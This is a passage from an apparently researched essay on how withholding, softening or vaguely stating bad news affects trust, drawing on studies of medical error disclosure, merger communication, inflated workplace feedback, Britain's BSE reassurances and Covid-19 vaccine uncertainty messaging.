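Nearly 40% of respondents said nobody had discussed the error with anyone except family and friends. Some of their doctors may have stayed silent because they didn't know the patient suspected an error, or because they believed there hadn't been one, rather than to conceal it. The survey leaves out patients who never found out about an error.

*Associations Between Organizational Communication and Patients' Experience of Prolonged Emotional Impact* (Sokol-Hessner et al., 2024), a larger American survey, helps distinguish the effects of silence from those of poor communication. It covered 451 people who reported a medical error that had happened at least a year earlier. About 31% said the emotional effects had lasted more than a month, and another 20% said more than a year.

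Patients whose hospitals communicated in ways contrary to national disclosure guidelines had 4.6 times the odds of effects lasting more than a year, compared with patients whose hospitals followed the guidelines. The odds were only 1.9 times as high when the hospital said nothing and the patient did not report the error either. A bad conversation may therefore hurt more than no conversation. But patients who don't report an error may have been less upset by it to begin with, and physical harm mattered more than bad communication or silence (6.8 times the odds). Sokol-Hessner and colleagues studied distress rather than trust.

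### A randomised comparison of admission and evasion

An experiment can rule out severity as an explanation by pairing the same error with an open doctor for some people and an evasive one for others. Mazor, Simon and colleagues (2004) did this in *Health plan members' views about disclosure of medical errors*, using questionnaires mailed to 1,500 randomly chosen members of a New England health plan, 66% of whom replied.

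Each questionnaire described an error followed by a conversation between the doctor and the patient. There were eight versions, which varied three things independently:

1. The doctor had either failed to check for a penicillin allergy or failed to monitor an epilepsy drug properly.
2. The result was either life-threatening or less serious.
3. The doctor either accepted responsibility and apologised, or expressed regret without doing either.

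Respondents who read a version in which the doctor accepted responsibility said they would trust him more, be more satisfied and be less likely to change doctors. Because the versions were assigned at random, the doctor's words must have caused the difference. Almost all respondents (98.8%) also said they would want to know about an error.

In both versions the reader already knew about the error, so the experiment compared an honest admission with an evasion that the patient sees through. It did not test what happens when the patient never discovers the error, which is what a doctor who says nothing is hoping for.

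The answers are also predictions. People imagining an injury can say what they would think fair, and the comparison shows which features of the conversation affect their judgement. But they may act differently after a real injury. A patient who said she would change doctors may be halfway through treatment and find that the next specialist has a three-month waiting list, and one who expected to be forgiving may be too upset to go back. Mazor and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the answers predict real behaviour. The Massachusetts survey is stronger on this point because its respondents reported what they had actually done. The results of both studies favour openness, and each study largely makes up for the other's weakness.

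A Korean study, *Evaluating the expected effects of disclosure of patient safety incidents*, also used hypothetical cases. Full disclosure raised the doctor's trust score by 1.24 points, and it fell by 1.85 points when the harm was major rather than minor. An honest explanation would therefore make up for much of the trust lost over a serious injury, but not all of it.

### Suspected cover-ups and half-open meetings

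Suspecting a cover-up can be enough to make a family sue. For *Factors That Prompted Families to File Medical Malpractice Claims Following Perinatal Injuries*, Hickson and colleagues (1992) asked families in Florida why they had sued after a baby's injury or death. Some said they had come to believe there was a cover-up, while others said they needed money for the child's care or wanted information they had not been able to get. Because the study included only families who had sued, it can't show how many others suspected a cover-up but didn't sue.

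Hågensen, Nilsen and colleagues (2018), in *The struggle against perceived negligence*, heard similar suspicions from 15 injured patients in Norway. One patient described a doctor who admitted that a colleague had made the wrong assessment. According to the patient, the hospital then began a cover-up, with rules about what staff could say. The patient was still glad the doctor had been honest and said it helped a little. All 15 had approached an official who handles complaints, so they were probably angrier than most injured patients.

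Hospitals are often only partly open with patients after an error. In 2013, Ireland introduced an "open disclosure" policy, under which staff should tell patients when something has gone wrong. For *Understanding what shapes patient and family experience of the open disclosure process*, De Brún, McAuliffe and colleagues (2026) interviewed six patients or relatives who had been through the process, along with five health professionals and five patient advocates.

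One relative said staff had glossed over what happened. They told her they understood her concern, but never said that the incident should not have happened. Advocates complained that hospitals avoided the words "open disclosure" and invited families to a "debrief" or a "family meeting" instead. When one advocate asked a consultant whether a meeting was open disclosure, he replied that all his meetings were. Some families left without knowing whether they had attended a disclosure meeting or what would happen next.

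One patient was promised information about her case but later learned that she could not have it. She said this increased her mistrust and made it harder to come to terms with what had happened, because she was missing parts of the story. She added that patients would eventually get the information anyway.

Staff can seem to be withholding information that they don't have. One health professional recalled going into a meeting without key information from medical colleagues. The staff became defensive, and the family concluded that they were hiding the truth. De Brún and colleagues recommend that staff agree beforehand on what they know and what they still have to find out. A family that hears "we don't have the blood results yet, and we'll ring you on Thursday" has less reason to suspect that staff are hiding something, as long as they ring when they said they would.

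Even a late admission had some value. A woman whose diagnosis doctors had missed many times took legal action to get an acknowledgement and an apology. She was relieved when they came, but said she should not have had to pursue them. She no longer trusts her health care, and she asks for all her records whenever she has a test or sees her family doctor. A mother whose child was involved in a less serious incident said the clinician had admitted the mistake immediately. She trusted him completely and later brought her daughter back to see him.

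The second incident did less harm, which may explain much of the difference. The researchers also recruited participants through hospital staff and advocacy groups, and six patients and relatives are too few to show how common these reactions are. But the interviews suggest reasons for the survey results. The mother went back to a clinician who had shown he would tell her when he was wrong, while the woman with the missed diagnosis had to check everything herself.

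### Whether disclosure costs trust or invites lawsuits

Telling patients about an error probably does create distrust in some who had none before. If a patient would never have found out, an honest conversation gives her a new reason to doubt the doctor's competence. None of the studies above can rule this out, because everyone in them already knew or believed that there had been an error. They found that once a patient knows, she responds better to a doctor who is open about it.

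A doctor can't be sure of keeping the error secret, though, since another doctor may reveal it. In *Public preferences and attitudes towards the disclosure of medical errors*, a survey in Iran, respondents expected patients to be less likely to complain if the doctor responsible told them about the error, but didn't expect the same effect if another doctor told them.

Telling patients what happened may lead to fewer lawsuits than feared. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that few of the events handled through a programme called CARe (Communication, Apology and Resolution) at six Massachusetts hospitals led to litigation. Michelle Mello, a Stanford researcher, thought a likely reason was that explaining what had happened defused patients' anger.

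About three-quarters of the harmful events at these hospitals turned out not to be anyone's error, so staff could often truthfully tell an injured patient that nobody had made a mistake. A patient has more reason to believe this at a hospital that admits its errors.

A much larger study by Painter and colleagues, described by Miziara and Miziara, covered nearly 1.6 million patients and 15,028 disclosures of serious events, and found no association between disclosure and an overall increase in malpractice claims. Disclosure may still lead some patients to sue by alerting them to an error, while calming others who would have sued, so that the total stays much the same.

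Studies of hypothetical errors also suggest that disclosure offers limited protection against lawsuits. In the experiment by Mazor and colleagues, full disclosure made readers less likely to seek legal advice in only one of the four combinations of error and outcome. *Disclosing Medical Errors to Patients* (2009) states that a full apology may not change the desire to sue. In the Korean study, however, full disclosure roughly halved the compensation people expected.

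Lawsuits are a poor measure of trust. In the Massachusetts survey, only 7% of those who had discussed the error outside their family and friends consulted a lawyer, far fewer than the share who avoided the doctor. A hospital that counts its claims will miss most of the patients who no longer trust it. And someone who sues may need money for a wheelchair but still trust the surgeon who explained why it was necessary.

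### When the doctor meant to be kind

The Massachusetts figures probably overstate how many patients would avoid a doctor who had hidden something out of kindness. Those patients were reacting to an injury and an apparent lack of skill as well as to silence, and no calculation can isolate the effect of the silence. A doctor who softens a prognosis may have treated the cancer well. His patient can also attribute the softening to kindness, if she believes that was his motive.

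Problems caused by how people find out are more likely to carry over. An Irish patient said staff repeatedly told her she would be fine. They probably meant to comfort her, but she was living a life she did not want and felt they were dismissing that. The Japanese men with liver cancer likewise noticed that their doctors' explanations didn't match how ill they felt, and they grew angry.

The difference between avoiding one doctor and distrusting health care in general should also apply when patients are deceived out of kindness. A patient misled about her prognosis might leave her oncologist but still trust medicine, or stay with him and start requesting copies of every report. A study with only one question about trust could miss either reaction.

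The benefit of admitting an error probably partly carries over too. Suppose the doctor who told the woman her scan was clear calls her the week after the wedding, explains what he saw and apologises for misleading her. She may be angry, but she will have learned the truth from him and can ask him why he did it. If she reads the radiologist's report before he calls, the same explanation will sound more like an excuse.

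## Employees given partial news or softened feedback

Managers, like doctors, sometimes withhold bad news to protect people, but managers usually have more to gain from silence. An employee who hears that a rival may buy the company could start looking for another job, and one who hears that his report was poor might argue about it.

### Frank news about a merger

The closest thing to a real test of candour at work is a field experiment that Schweiger and DeNisi published in 1991 as *Communication with employees following a merger*. After their company announced a merger, employees at one plant received a "realistic merger preview", a programme of frank communication about it, while employees at another plant received only limited information. Schweiger and DeNisi measured employees' stress, job satisfaction, commitment to the company, and belief in its honesty and trustworthiness four times,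 beginning before the announcement.

The preview reduced the merger's harm, and the benefit lasted until the end of the study. Some measures returned to about where they had been before the announcement. This is a little surprising, because an honest account of a merger can contain a lot of bad news. *Is Communication Always Helpful?* cites a possible explanation from Schweiger and DeNisi, that uncertainty causes more stress than the change itself. An employee can start planning if she knows that her department will move to another town in June, but not if she knows only that changes are coming.

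A comparison of only two plants is weak evidence. *The Neglected Science and Art of Quasi-Experimentation*, a paper on research methods, lists differences between sites among the rival explanations for results in studies of organisations. It adds that organisations change while researchers study them. The plant with the preview might have had a better manager or safer jobs. Measuring both plants at the start helps, because a constant difference between them can't explain a later change. But something might have happened at only one plant halfway through the study, such as a popular manager resigning.

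Surveying more employees at the same two plants would not solve this, because everyone at a plant has the same management. Even if a coin flip had decided which plant got the preview, it would have had a one-in-two chance of picking the plant that was going to cope better anyway. With five pairs of plants, the chance of that happening in every pair would be one in 32.

The experiment also compared candour with silence, so it didn't measure how employees react when they discover that something was hidden from them. Employees at the second plant knew about the merger and could presumably tell that they weren't hearing much about it. A worker who learns in November that her manager has known since June that her job would be cut might lose more trust than they did, because she has caught someone hiding a particular fact.

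Other merger research supports the same conclusion, but its methods are weaker. Kramer, Dougherty and Pierce (2004), in *Managing Uncertainty during a Corporate Acquisition*, surveyed airline pilots three times while another airline was taking over theirs. Communication helped reduce the pilots' uncertainty and predicted how they felt about the acquisition. However, the number of participants fell from 140 to 104, and the pilots who dropped out may have been unhappier than the rest.

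*The impact of change process and context on change reactions and turnover*, another study that followed employees through a merger, found that anxiety fell as people attended more information sessions. Attendance was voluntary, so people who already trusted the company may have gone to more sessions. Employees who felt that earlier changes had gone badly were also less committed to the merger. A company that handles one reorganisation badly may therefore start the next with less goodwill, although these employees may have been unhappy about something other than secrecy.

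Angwin, Mellahi and colleagues (2014) argue that different types of communication during a merger may affect employees' commitment quite differently. They note that researchers expect poor communication to lower trust and commitment, and that the usual rule of thumb is that more communication is better. But a company could send its staff a cheerful newsletter every week without telling them whether they will keep their jobs.

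### Managers' reasons for keeping quiet

*Breaking the News* (West, Bourgeois and Yemen, 2001), a business school teaching note, asks when managers should tell employees about a pending merger and who should tell them. It warns that merely mentioning a merger can spread misinformation and half-truths. A manager may therefore have good reasons to wait.

One reason a manager may withhold news is that she doesn't know what will happen. Merger talks can collapse, and a plan to close a plant can change several times before anyone signs it. If she tells 300 people that their plant may close and it stays open, she has frightened them for nothing, and some of them may already have taken worse jobs elsewhere.

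The law may also stop a manager from sharing news. A company with publicly traded shares generally can't tell its whole workforce about a merger before it tells the market, because employees could trade on the news. The two companies may also have signed a confidentiality agreement. A manager who keeps quiet for these reasons is following rules, not deciding what is good for employees, and they may well forgive her once they know the rules, though they are less likely to forgive her for saying that nothing was going on.

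Companies also worry that people will leave if they hear the news. The employees who can most easily find other work are often those the company most needs, and if they go, their colleagues may lose their jobs too. This is a serious argument for silence, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that silence spares employees pointless worry. If the company expects people to resign when they hear the news, it knows the news is useful to them. An employee about to take out a mortgage, for example, would certainly want it.

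A manager can sometimes avoid deceiving anyone by saying that she can't discuss the company's plans until after the board meets on the 12th. Like the doctor who postpones test results, she has to give the same answer when she has nothing to hide, or her refusal will start a rumour.

### Rumour and late discovery

Employees who can't get an answer from management ask each other. Suppose people in the canteen say in June that the warehouse will close, the manager denies it, and in September it closes. Employees learn that the rumour was more reliable than the manager, so they have less reason to believe the next denial, even if it is true. The company has then lost its best way to stop false rumours, and those can make people resign too.

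There is little evidence to test this reasoning, though. Very little research from 2024 to 2026 examines employees who discovered that managers had withheld news of layoffs or restructuring. No study seems to have compared their trust, resignations or reliance on rumour with those of colleagues who were told promptly. Such a comparison would be difficult because losing a job lowers trust in an employer however the news arrives.

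Asking people to imagine the situation isn't an easy substitute for studying real cases. When working adults read scenarios that varied how they first heard about a merger, their commitment and anxiety did not always differ as researchers expected. It is probably easier to stay calm about a hypothetical job loss than a real one.

### Why people inflate feedback

A manager can soften feedback for one employee without anyone else knowing, whereas a merger affects everyone at once. Researchers have measured this softening in experiments by asking people what they privately think of someone's work and then what they would share.

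*Lying Because We Care* (2017), by Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis, is part of Lupoli's dissertation. In its first experiment, 396 students privately rated a poor essay, supposedly by an applicant to graduate school. Some then read a message from the writer about the death of a cousin two days earlier, while others read one about a trip to buy groceries. The students rated the essay again, knowing that the writer would see this second rating and could use it to improve the essay before entering it for a prize.

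Students who had read about groceries raised their rating by an average of 2.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who had read about the death raised it by 5.4. The second group said they cared more about not hurting the writer, which partly explained the difference. The two groups did not reliably differ in how much they cared about being honest or helping the writer improve.

Kindness probably accounts for most of the effect. A sympathetic reader might have honestly changed her mind about the essay, for example by blaming the mistakes on grief, and students who had read about the death did think the writer warmer and more competent. But the effect remained after Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis adjusted for these impressions.

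The inflation was also small. The average shared rating was only about 30, so a typical writer would still have learned that the essay was bad. But nobody told the students that the writer would learn who they were, so they had no awkward conversation to fear. A manager who has to keep working with the employee has that further reason to inflate feedback.

In the second experiment, 139 online workers rated an essay by another worker, who could use the feedback to earn a bonus. People with more compassionate personalities inflated their ratings slightly more (correlation 0.18). They also said they cared more about giving honest feedback and helping the writer improve. Apparently people can value honest feedback, believe they are giving it, and still soften it.

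In both experiments, the writer could have benefited from honest feedback, so it is hard to defend softening it as a way to spare them unnecessary harm. Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis also cite research in which inflated feedback harmed people's performance and led them to avoid challenges.

Women seem to receive more softened feedback than men. *Women are told more white lies in evaluations than men* (2020) reports on two studies from Lily Jampol and Vivian Zayas's paper *Gendered White Lies*. In one, participants gave feedback directly to a male and a female writer, and inflated the woman's feedback more. In the other, which Becker's Hospital Review describes in *Women get more 'white lies' in performance reviews than men*, participants read comments from an imaginary manager that ranged from harsh and truthful to kind and untruthful, then guessed the employee's gender. They overwhelmingly guessed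 that an underperformer who got the kind, untruthful version was a woman.

PsyPost's *New research sheds light on why women receive less critical performance feedback* describes similar evidence from outside the laboratory. In an analysis of album reviews, female musicians received 10% more positive comment than men whose albums had the same star rating. However, critics write mainly for readers, so a review is not quite the same as feedback to the musician.

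INSEAD Knowledge's *Why Managers are Kinder to Women in Workplace Reviews* attributes managers' kinder reviews of women to a stereotype of women as "warmer", and warns that inflated feedback can keep a woman from getting important assignments, raises or promotions. She may discover the softening only when a colleague gets the promotion and her manager explains what has been wrong with her work for three years. Neither of Jampol and Zayas's studies followed anyone to that point, so they show who receives softened feedback but not how they feel about their managers afterwards.

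The guessing study suggests that people may doubt feedback even if they never discover that any was softened. If people generally expect managers to be gentler with women, a woman has a reason to doubt a good review that a man doesn't have, even if her manager meant all of it.

### When people doubt the motive for praise

The best experiments on doubted praise involve ethnicity rather than gender. Major, Kunstman and colleagues (2016), in *Suspicion of motives predicts minorities' responses to positive feedback in interracial interactions*, studied Latina students in the United States. Some suspected that white people are pleasant to minorities mainly out of fear of looking prejudiced. The researchers measured this suspicion beforehand with ten statements, five saying that white people avoid prejudice to escape disapproval and five saying that they do so out of conviction. The more a student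 agreed with the first five relative to the others, the higher her suspicion score.

The experiment most like a workplace was a mock job interview. Each student recorded a short speech introducing herself, then received written feedback from a white interviewer. The interviewer worked for the researchers, who had decided in advance whether she would write "I am really impressed with her!" or that she wasn't all that impressed. After giving the feedback, the interviewer questioned the student for five minutes and supervised a memory test.

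Students who weren't suspicious felt less stressed by an interviewer who had praised them than by one who had criticised them, while suspicious students found both equally stressful.

Major and colleagues also recorded how much blood each student's heart pumped and how much her blood vessels resisted the flow. When people feel able to meet a demand, the heart pumps more blood and the vessels relax. When they feel threatened, the vessels tighten and the heart pumps the same amount of blood or less. People can't easily fake these responses, which makes them useful when someone might be too polite to admit that a compliment worried them. During the memory test, more suspicious students showed a stronger threat response if they had received praise, but suspicion made no reliable difference among those who had received criticism. The pattern during the interview was similar but too weak to be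 statistically significant.

In an earlier experiment, each student gave a speech on why she would be a good friend, and a white or Latina partner wrote back that she would like to be close friends. Suspicious students showed more threat when the partner was white. Only 31 students had usable recordings, and the result depended partly on how the researchers adjusted for general sensitivity to rejection.

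In the last experiment, 72 students wrote an online profile and got the reply "You seem terrific! I would love to work with you!" from their evaluator, a fictitious white student. Half of them had included a photograph and stated their ethnicity. When the evaluator knew a student's ethnicity, the more suspicious students thought her less sincere and had lower self-esteem after reading the praise. When she didn't know, suspicion made no reliable difference to either. Suspicious students had not expected a worse evaluation, so they weren't simply pessimistic.

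These experiments were small. Major and colleagues estimate that they had a 40% to 78% chance of detecting the effects they were looking for, depending on the measure, and warn that positive results from such small samples are also less reliable. The researchers could not assign suspicion at random, so suspicious students may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways. These students also suspected a motive of self-protection rather than kindness. An employee whose mother has just died may feel pitied if she thinks that is why her manager is being nice, but she probably won't feel threatened in the same way.

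Related work does connect suspicion with trust. *Motives Matter* (Kunstman, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022) found that when Black college students attributed white instructors' behaviour to motives of this kind, they trusted the instructors less and felt less belonging. *Black Individuals' Suspicion of Whites' Motives Negatively Predicts Expected Efficacy* (Benbow, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) found that more suspicious people expected to deal less effectively with white partners.

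Suspicion can be accurate. In *Suspicion of White People's Motives Relates to Relative Accuracy*, minority participants watched four videos of white people talking to a Black peer. The more suspicious participants were better at judging how much each white person was acting out of concern for appearances. An employee who doubts her reviews may likewise have noticed something real about her manager.

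### What softening does to sincere praise

The student who read "You seem terrific!" could not tell whether the evaluator meant it. A suspicious student would presumably have doubted the same words just as much if a real classmate had written them sincerely. Softened feedback therefore keeps people from fully believing praise they have earned, just as softened results keep patients from fully believing a doctor's justified reassurance.

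How much praise loses depends on the way a manager softens it. Here are three employees with invented ratings out of 100.

| Employee | Honest rating | If the manager adds 10 to everyone | If the manager raises everyone below 70 to 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 85 | 95 | 85 |
| Ben | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Carla | 50 | 60 | 70 |

If the manager adds ten points to everyone's rating, employees who know she does this can subtract them, and Carla can still see that she is behind. If the manager instead raises every rating below 70 to 70, Ben and Carla get the same rating, and Ben can't tell whether he earned his.

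The students in Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis's first experiment softened their feedback even less predictably, depending on how sorry they felt for the writer. An employee whose manager does this can't easily tell how much the feedback was softened, because she doesn't know how sorry the manager felt for her. A good review in the month after a bereavement is particularly hard to interpret. Bosses have a similar problem with praise from their employees, who have an obvious reason to be nice.

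A manager who wants employees to believe her praise can give them something to check. An employee can compare "your forecast was within 2% of actual sales" with the sales figures, whereas "great job on the forecast" could be kindness. The manager can also have someone assess written work without knowing who wrote it. Similarly, in the last experiment by Major and colleagues, suspicious students took praise about as well as anyone else when the evaluator didn't know their ethnicity.

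## Officials who played down a health risk

On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that a fatal cattle disease had probably spread to people, after telling the public for years that beef was safe. The whole country found out on the same day, whereas an employee usually finds out alone that feedback was softened.

### How officials reassured people about beef

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. It spread through British herds from the 1980s, and scientists later linked it to variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal human disease. The BSE Inquiry (2000), a three-person committee led by the judge Lord Phillips, investigated how the government had handled BSE.

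Officials knew it was possible, but not certain, that BSE could infect people. *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* (Farrar and Davis, 2000) quotes the inquiry's description of "a known hazard to cattle and an unknown hazard to humans." Because of the possible risk to people, the government introduced measures to keep potentially infectious parts of cows out of food. From 1990 the disease also spread to other animals, which raised concern that people could catch it too. The government still insisted until 1996 that beef was safe to eat, according to The Caterer's *Conservatives misjudged risks of BSE*.

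The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers* reports that the government repeatedly told people beef was safe without explaining that BSE might pass to humans. Stephen Dorrell, then health secretary, went further and said there was "no conceivable risk from beef", although the government had already taken precautions against one. He later admitted on the radio that the statement was a mistake, according to BBC News' *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000). Officials could have said that the risk to people was probably very small but couldn't be ruled out, and that the new rules were a precaution.

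Officials had more than one reason for the policy, which the inquiry's report described as "sedation". The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* mentions both preventing panic among consumers and protecting beef exports. The inquiry did not think the government had put farmers' interests before consumers'. But a policy that calms shoppers also helps farmers and ministers, and a shopper who learns of it later can't easily tell whom it was meant to help.

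Ministers may also have received softened information. According to The Independent's *Public misled over BSE*, the inquiry found that advisers had repeatedly watered down their risk assessments for fear of alarming the public. If an adviser leaves out some of the doubt and a minister leaves out more, the public can hear a much more confident message than either would have given alone.

The government did not explain the possible danger even to the people who had to carry out and enforce the precautions. A slaughterhouse worker who thinks a rule only concerns animal disease has less reason to follow it carefully, much as a teenager who doesn't know she has HIV has less reason to take her tablets.

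### Whether the government lied

The BSE inquiry found that officials sincerely believed the risk to people was remote. *Public misled over BSE* quotes its finding that "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen". The inquiry therefore concluded that the government had not lied about BSE, though many people believe it had. *Whitehall condemned over BSE*, a press report, says the inquiry blamed a culture of secrecy in the agriculture ministry, poor communication between departments, and an overriding wish to avoid a health scare.

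Newspapers that said ministers had "misled" the public were also right. Someone who thinks a risk is remote can honestly say that beef is safe, but if he leaves out the evidence that worries other people, his listeners will be more certain than they should be. This is protective withholding, even though he believes what he says.

His sincerity is not a complete defence, because officials who would have to deal with frightened shoppers and lost exports had a strong motive to believe the risk was remote.

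In a Commons debate (Hansard, 2001), an MP said the inquiry's report showed that ministers had given Parliament misleading answers but did not address whether they had done so deliberately. He added that farmers and the families of people with CJD felt bitterly betrayed because nobody who had been in office had apologised or explained. The Lancet's *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* observed that the media had looked for individuals to blame, whereas the report mostly blamed departments, committees and systems of communication. That may have been fair, but it left no particular person to apologise to the families.

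### What the announcement did to public confidence

Dorrell, the minister who announced the probable link, had earlier ruled out any conceivable risk. The inquiry's summary, as quoted by a minister in the Commons, states that "the public felt that they had been betrayed" (Hansard, 2000). It adds that the affair damaged confidence in government statements about risk. The Telegraph put it more strongly, reporting that the public felt it had been lied to.

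A sincere reassurance seems to have damaged the government's credibility about as much as a lie would have. People could compare the March 1996 announcement with the earlier claim that "beef is safe", but they could not know what officials had privately believed. Four and a half years later, the inquiry found that nobody had lied, but by then most people had presumably made up their minds.

The inquiry was describing a national mood, though, which is hard to measure. Beef sales would not help much, because a woman who stopped buying beef that week may have believed the government's announcement rather than distrusted the government. Her reaction to the next official reassurance about food would be more informative. And as with a cancer diagnosis, people received frightening news and evidence of concealment together. To separate their effects, we would need a second country whose officials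 had admitted the uncertainty from the start and then had to make the same announcement.

The inquiry recommended that governments be open about risks to people, even those that seem unlikely, according to The Health Foundation. An official in 1990 could have replied that if he mentioned a small chance of a fatal brain disease, people would hear only "fatal brain disease". Farmers might then have gone bankrupt over a danger that could easily have turned out not to exist. This worry is reasonable, and researchers have since tested a similar one with vaccines.

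### Open and vague messages about vaccines

Michael Bang Petersen and his colleagues compared ways of describing a hypothetical Covid-19 vaccine in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021). Their experiments had more than 13,000 participants, half Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns report in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* that some participants read openly unfavourable information, for example that the vaccine was less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine. Others read vague reassurance, such as that it was "sufficiently effective" or had "acceptable" side effects.

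People who read about the vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to accept it, but they trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to accept the vaccine, and it lowered trust and encouraged belief in conspiracy theories.

The immediate loss of acceptance from being open therefore depends on what openness is compared with. People accept a bad vaccine less readily than a good one when both are described openly, but an official whose vaccine has drawbacks can't honestly describe it as a good one. His realistic alternative is to be vague, and Stedtnitz and colleagues note that openness reduced willingness barely more than vagueness did.

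Participants who read that the side effects were "acceptable" never learned what those effects were, so their lower trust did not come from discovering withheld facts. They apparently noticed that the message was evasive. Officials who are vague may therefore lose some trust straight away, even if the missing facts never come out.

A British trial in April 2021 compared a message meant to persuade people to get vaccinated with one that gave a balanced account of the evidence. People found the balanced message no less trustworthy, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine, whom a vaccination campaign most needs to reach, found it slightly more trustworthy.

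Some people who are hesitant about vaccines blame official communication for their doubts. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports on a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 61%, or roughly a fifth of everyone surveyed, felt that key information had been missing. But people who already distrusted vaccines may have found this an easy reason to give, and the survey left out people who heard the same messages and were never hesitant.

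### When a confident announcement turns out to be wrong

In November 2020, before most people knew how well the real Covid-19 vaccines worked, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tested what happens when contrary news follows an official announcement. They asked 328 adults in Britain to imagine the following sequence:

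1. A government health representative announces a vaccine on the news. Half the participants read a confident announcement that the vaccine "is 60% effective", will significantly reduce infections and will allow the government to lift restrictions. The other half read that it is between 50% and 70% effective, that the data do not allow a more precise estimate, and that it will "hopefully" reduce infections.
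2. A week later, the participant looks up the research before deciding whether to have the vaccine. The most reliable study puts its effectiveness nearer to 40%.

Participants rated the representative and the vaccine after each step. After the announcement, the two groups were equally trusting and equally willing to be vaccinated, so admitting uncertainty had no visible downside. After the contrary news, both groups lost trust, but the group that had read the confident announcement lost more.

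| Rating after the contrary news | Advantage of the uncertain announcement (*d*) | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the representative | 0.34 | Yes |
| Confidence in the representative | 0.38 | Yes |
| How effective the vaccine seemed | 0.22 | Just |
| Willingness to be vaccinated | 0.20 | Not quite |

A *d* of 0.34 is a modest effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the uncertain announcement would be more trusting about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The final difference in willingness was not quite statistically significant, but willingness fell significantly more in the group that had read the confident announcement.

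The representative who admitted uncertainty was also wrong, since 40% is well below the bottom of the range. People seem to have given credit for the admission itself, or at least to have been less surprised. The uncertain version combined a range, an explanation and more cautious wording throughout, so it is hard to say which of these helped.

Batteux and colleagues came close to testing how people react when they discover that information was withheld, but they did not tell participants that the confident representative had known about the uncertainty and left it out. Participants could have taken the announcement for an honest mistake, just as the cancer patients in Houston could have thought the optimistic doctor was honestly mistaken when they read that the patient had got worse. Some participants in the vaccine study probably did suspect that the government had misled them into getting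 vaccinated, and Batteux and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the loss of trust. Participants would presumably have lost more trust if they had known for certain that the representative had concealed the uncertainty.

Stedtnitz and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 2,165 people in Britain on 22 December 2020. Participants who received information about a hypothetical vaccine all got a single best estimate of either how well it worked or how often it caused serious side effects. Some also got a range around the estimate, and others got the range and an explanation of why nobody could be more exact. Participants then read an update, based on a few months of use, with a figure that was worse than the estimate but just inside the range.

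At first, the range did not make people less willing to be vaccinated. The only measurable drawback was that people who saw the range with an explanation rated the vaccine 0.16 points less safe on a seven-point scale. After the update about effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to be vaccinated than people who had seen only the estimate, and less likely to say the vaccine had turned out worse than expected.

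The results for side effects were in the same direction but not quite statistically significant. The rate rose from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, yet 36% of those who had seen only the estimate said the new rate was what they had expected. This may be because a tripled risk doesn't feel like bad news when both rates are tiny. Stedtnitz and colleagues did not measure trust in the source, so their results support Batteux and colleagues' finding on willingness but can't confirm the effect on trust.

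More direct support comes from a study whose author spoke to Undark for *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024). When the evidence later proved wrong, people in the study had more trust in a communicator who had explained the uncertainty at the outset.

Forecasts of deaths raised the same problem early in the pandemic. Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. They found that playing down the uncertainty in projections could raise support in the short term, but reversals could reduce that gain or lower trust in science. Stedtnitz and colleagues point out that participants in one of these experiments learned the earlier estimate and the worse outcome at the same time, so they had not relied on a confident forecast before seeing it fail. That experiment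 is therefore weaker evidence than the two British ones about how people react when they discover that uncertainty was played down.

Criticism of the models eroded trust in science when it came from Democrats but not when it came from Republicans, according to PsyPost (2020). Americans may have expected Republicans to criticise the models and so learned little when they did. Kriner warned that people might react differently as the science became more politicised.

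### When officials exaggerate the doubt

Officials can also claim more uncertainty than there is. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public-health agency, changed its web page on vaccines and autism. The old text said there was no link, which is the scientific consensus. The new text emphasised that a link could not be ruled out.

An international team then showed 2,989 American adults the old text, the new text or neither. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), people who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted the CDC less. They were more open to conspiracy theories and other kinds of science denial, as the University of Erfurt's *New study* also reports.

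This is consistent with the British experiments, in which there really was too little data for a precise figure. An official who says "between 50% and 70%" is telling people how much he knows. Stressing doubts about a settled question misinforms them, which is the opposite error to that of the officials who reassured people about beef. So adding caveats doesn't reliably earn trust. Some readers may also have lost trust because they noticed that the new text conflicted with what the CDC and their own doctors had told them for years.

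### Acceptance now and trust later

Together, these experiments suggest that officials do face a trade-off between immediate acceptance and later trust, but that it is often smaller than they fear. Telling people about a vaccine's drawbacks makes some of them less willing to have it, but telling them that an estimate is uncertain does little or no harm, at least if the official gives a range.

Vaguer admissions of uncertainty seem to do more harm. Batteux and colleagues cite an earlier study of a hypothetical pandemic in which statements such as "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be" lowered willingness and trust. Stedtnitz and colleagues describe another study, by Kelp and colleagues (2022), in which an uncertain message put people off, especially those who were already reluctant. But the more certain message also made much stronger claims, including 100% effectiveness against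 severe disease, while the uncertain one gave no figures. People may have been reacting to the weaker claims or the missing figures rather than the uncertainty.

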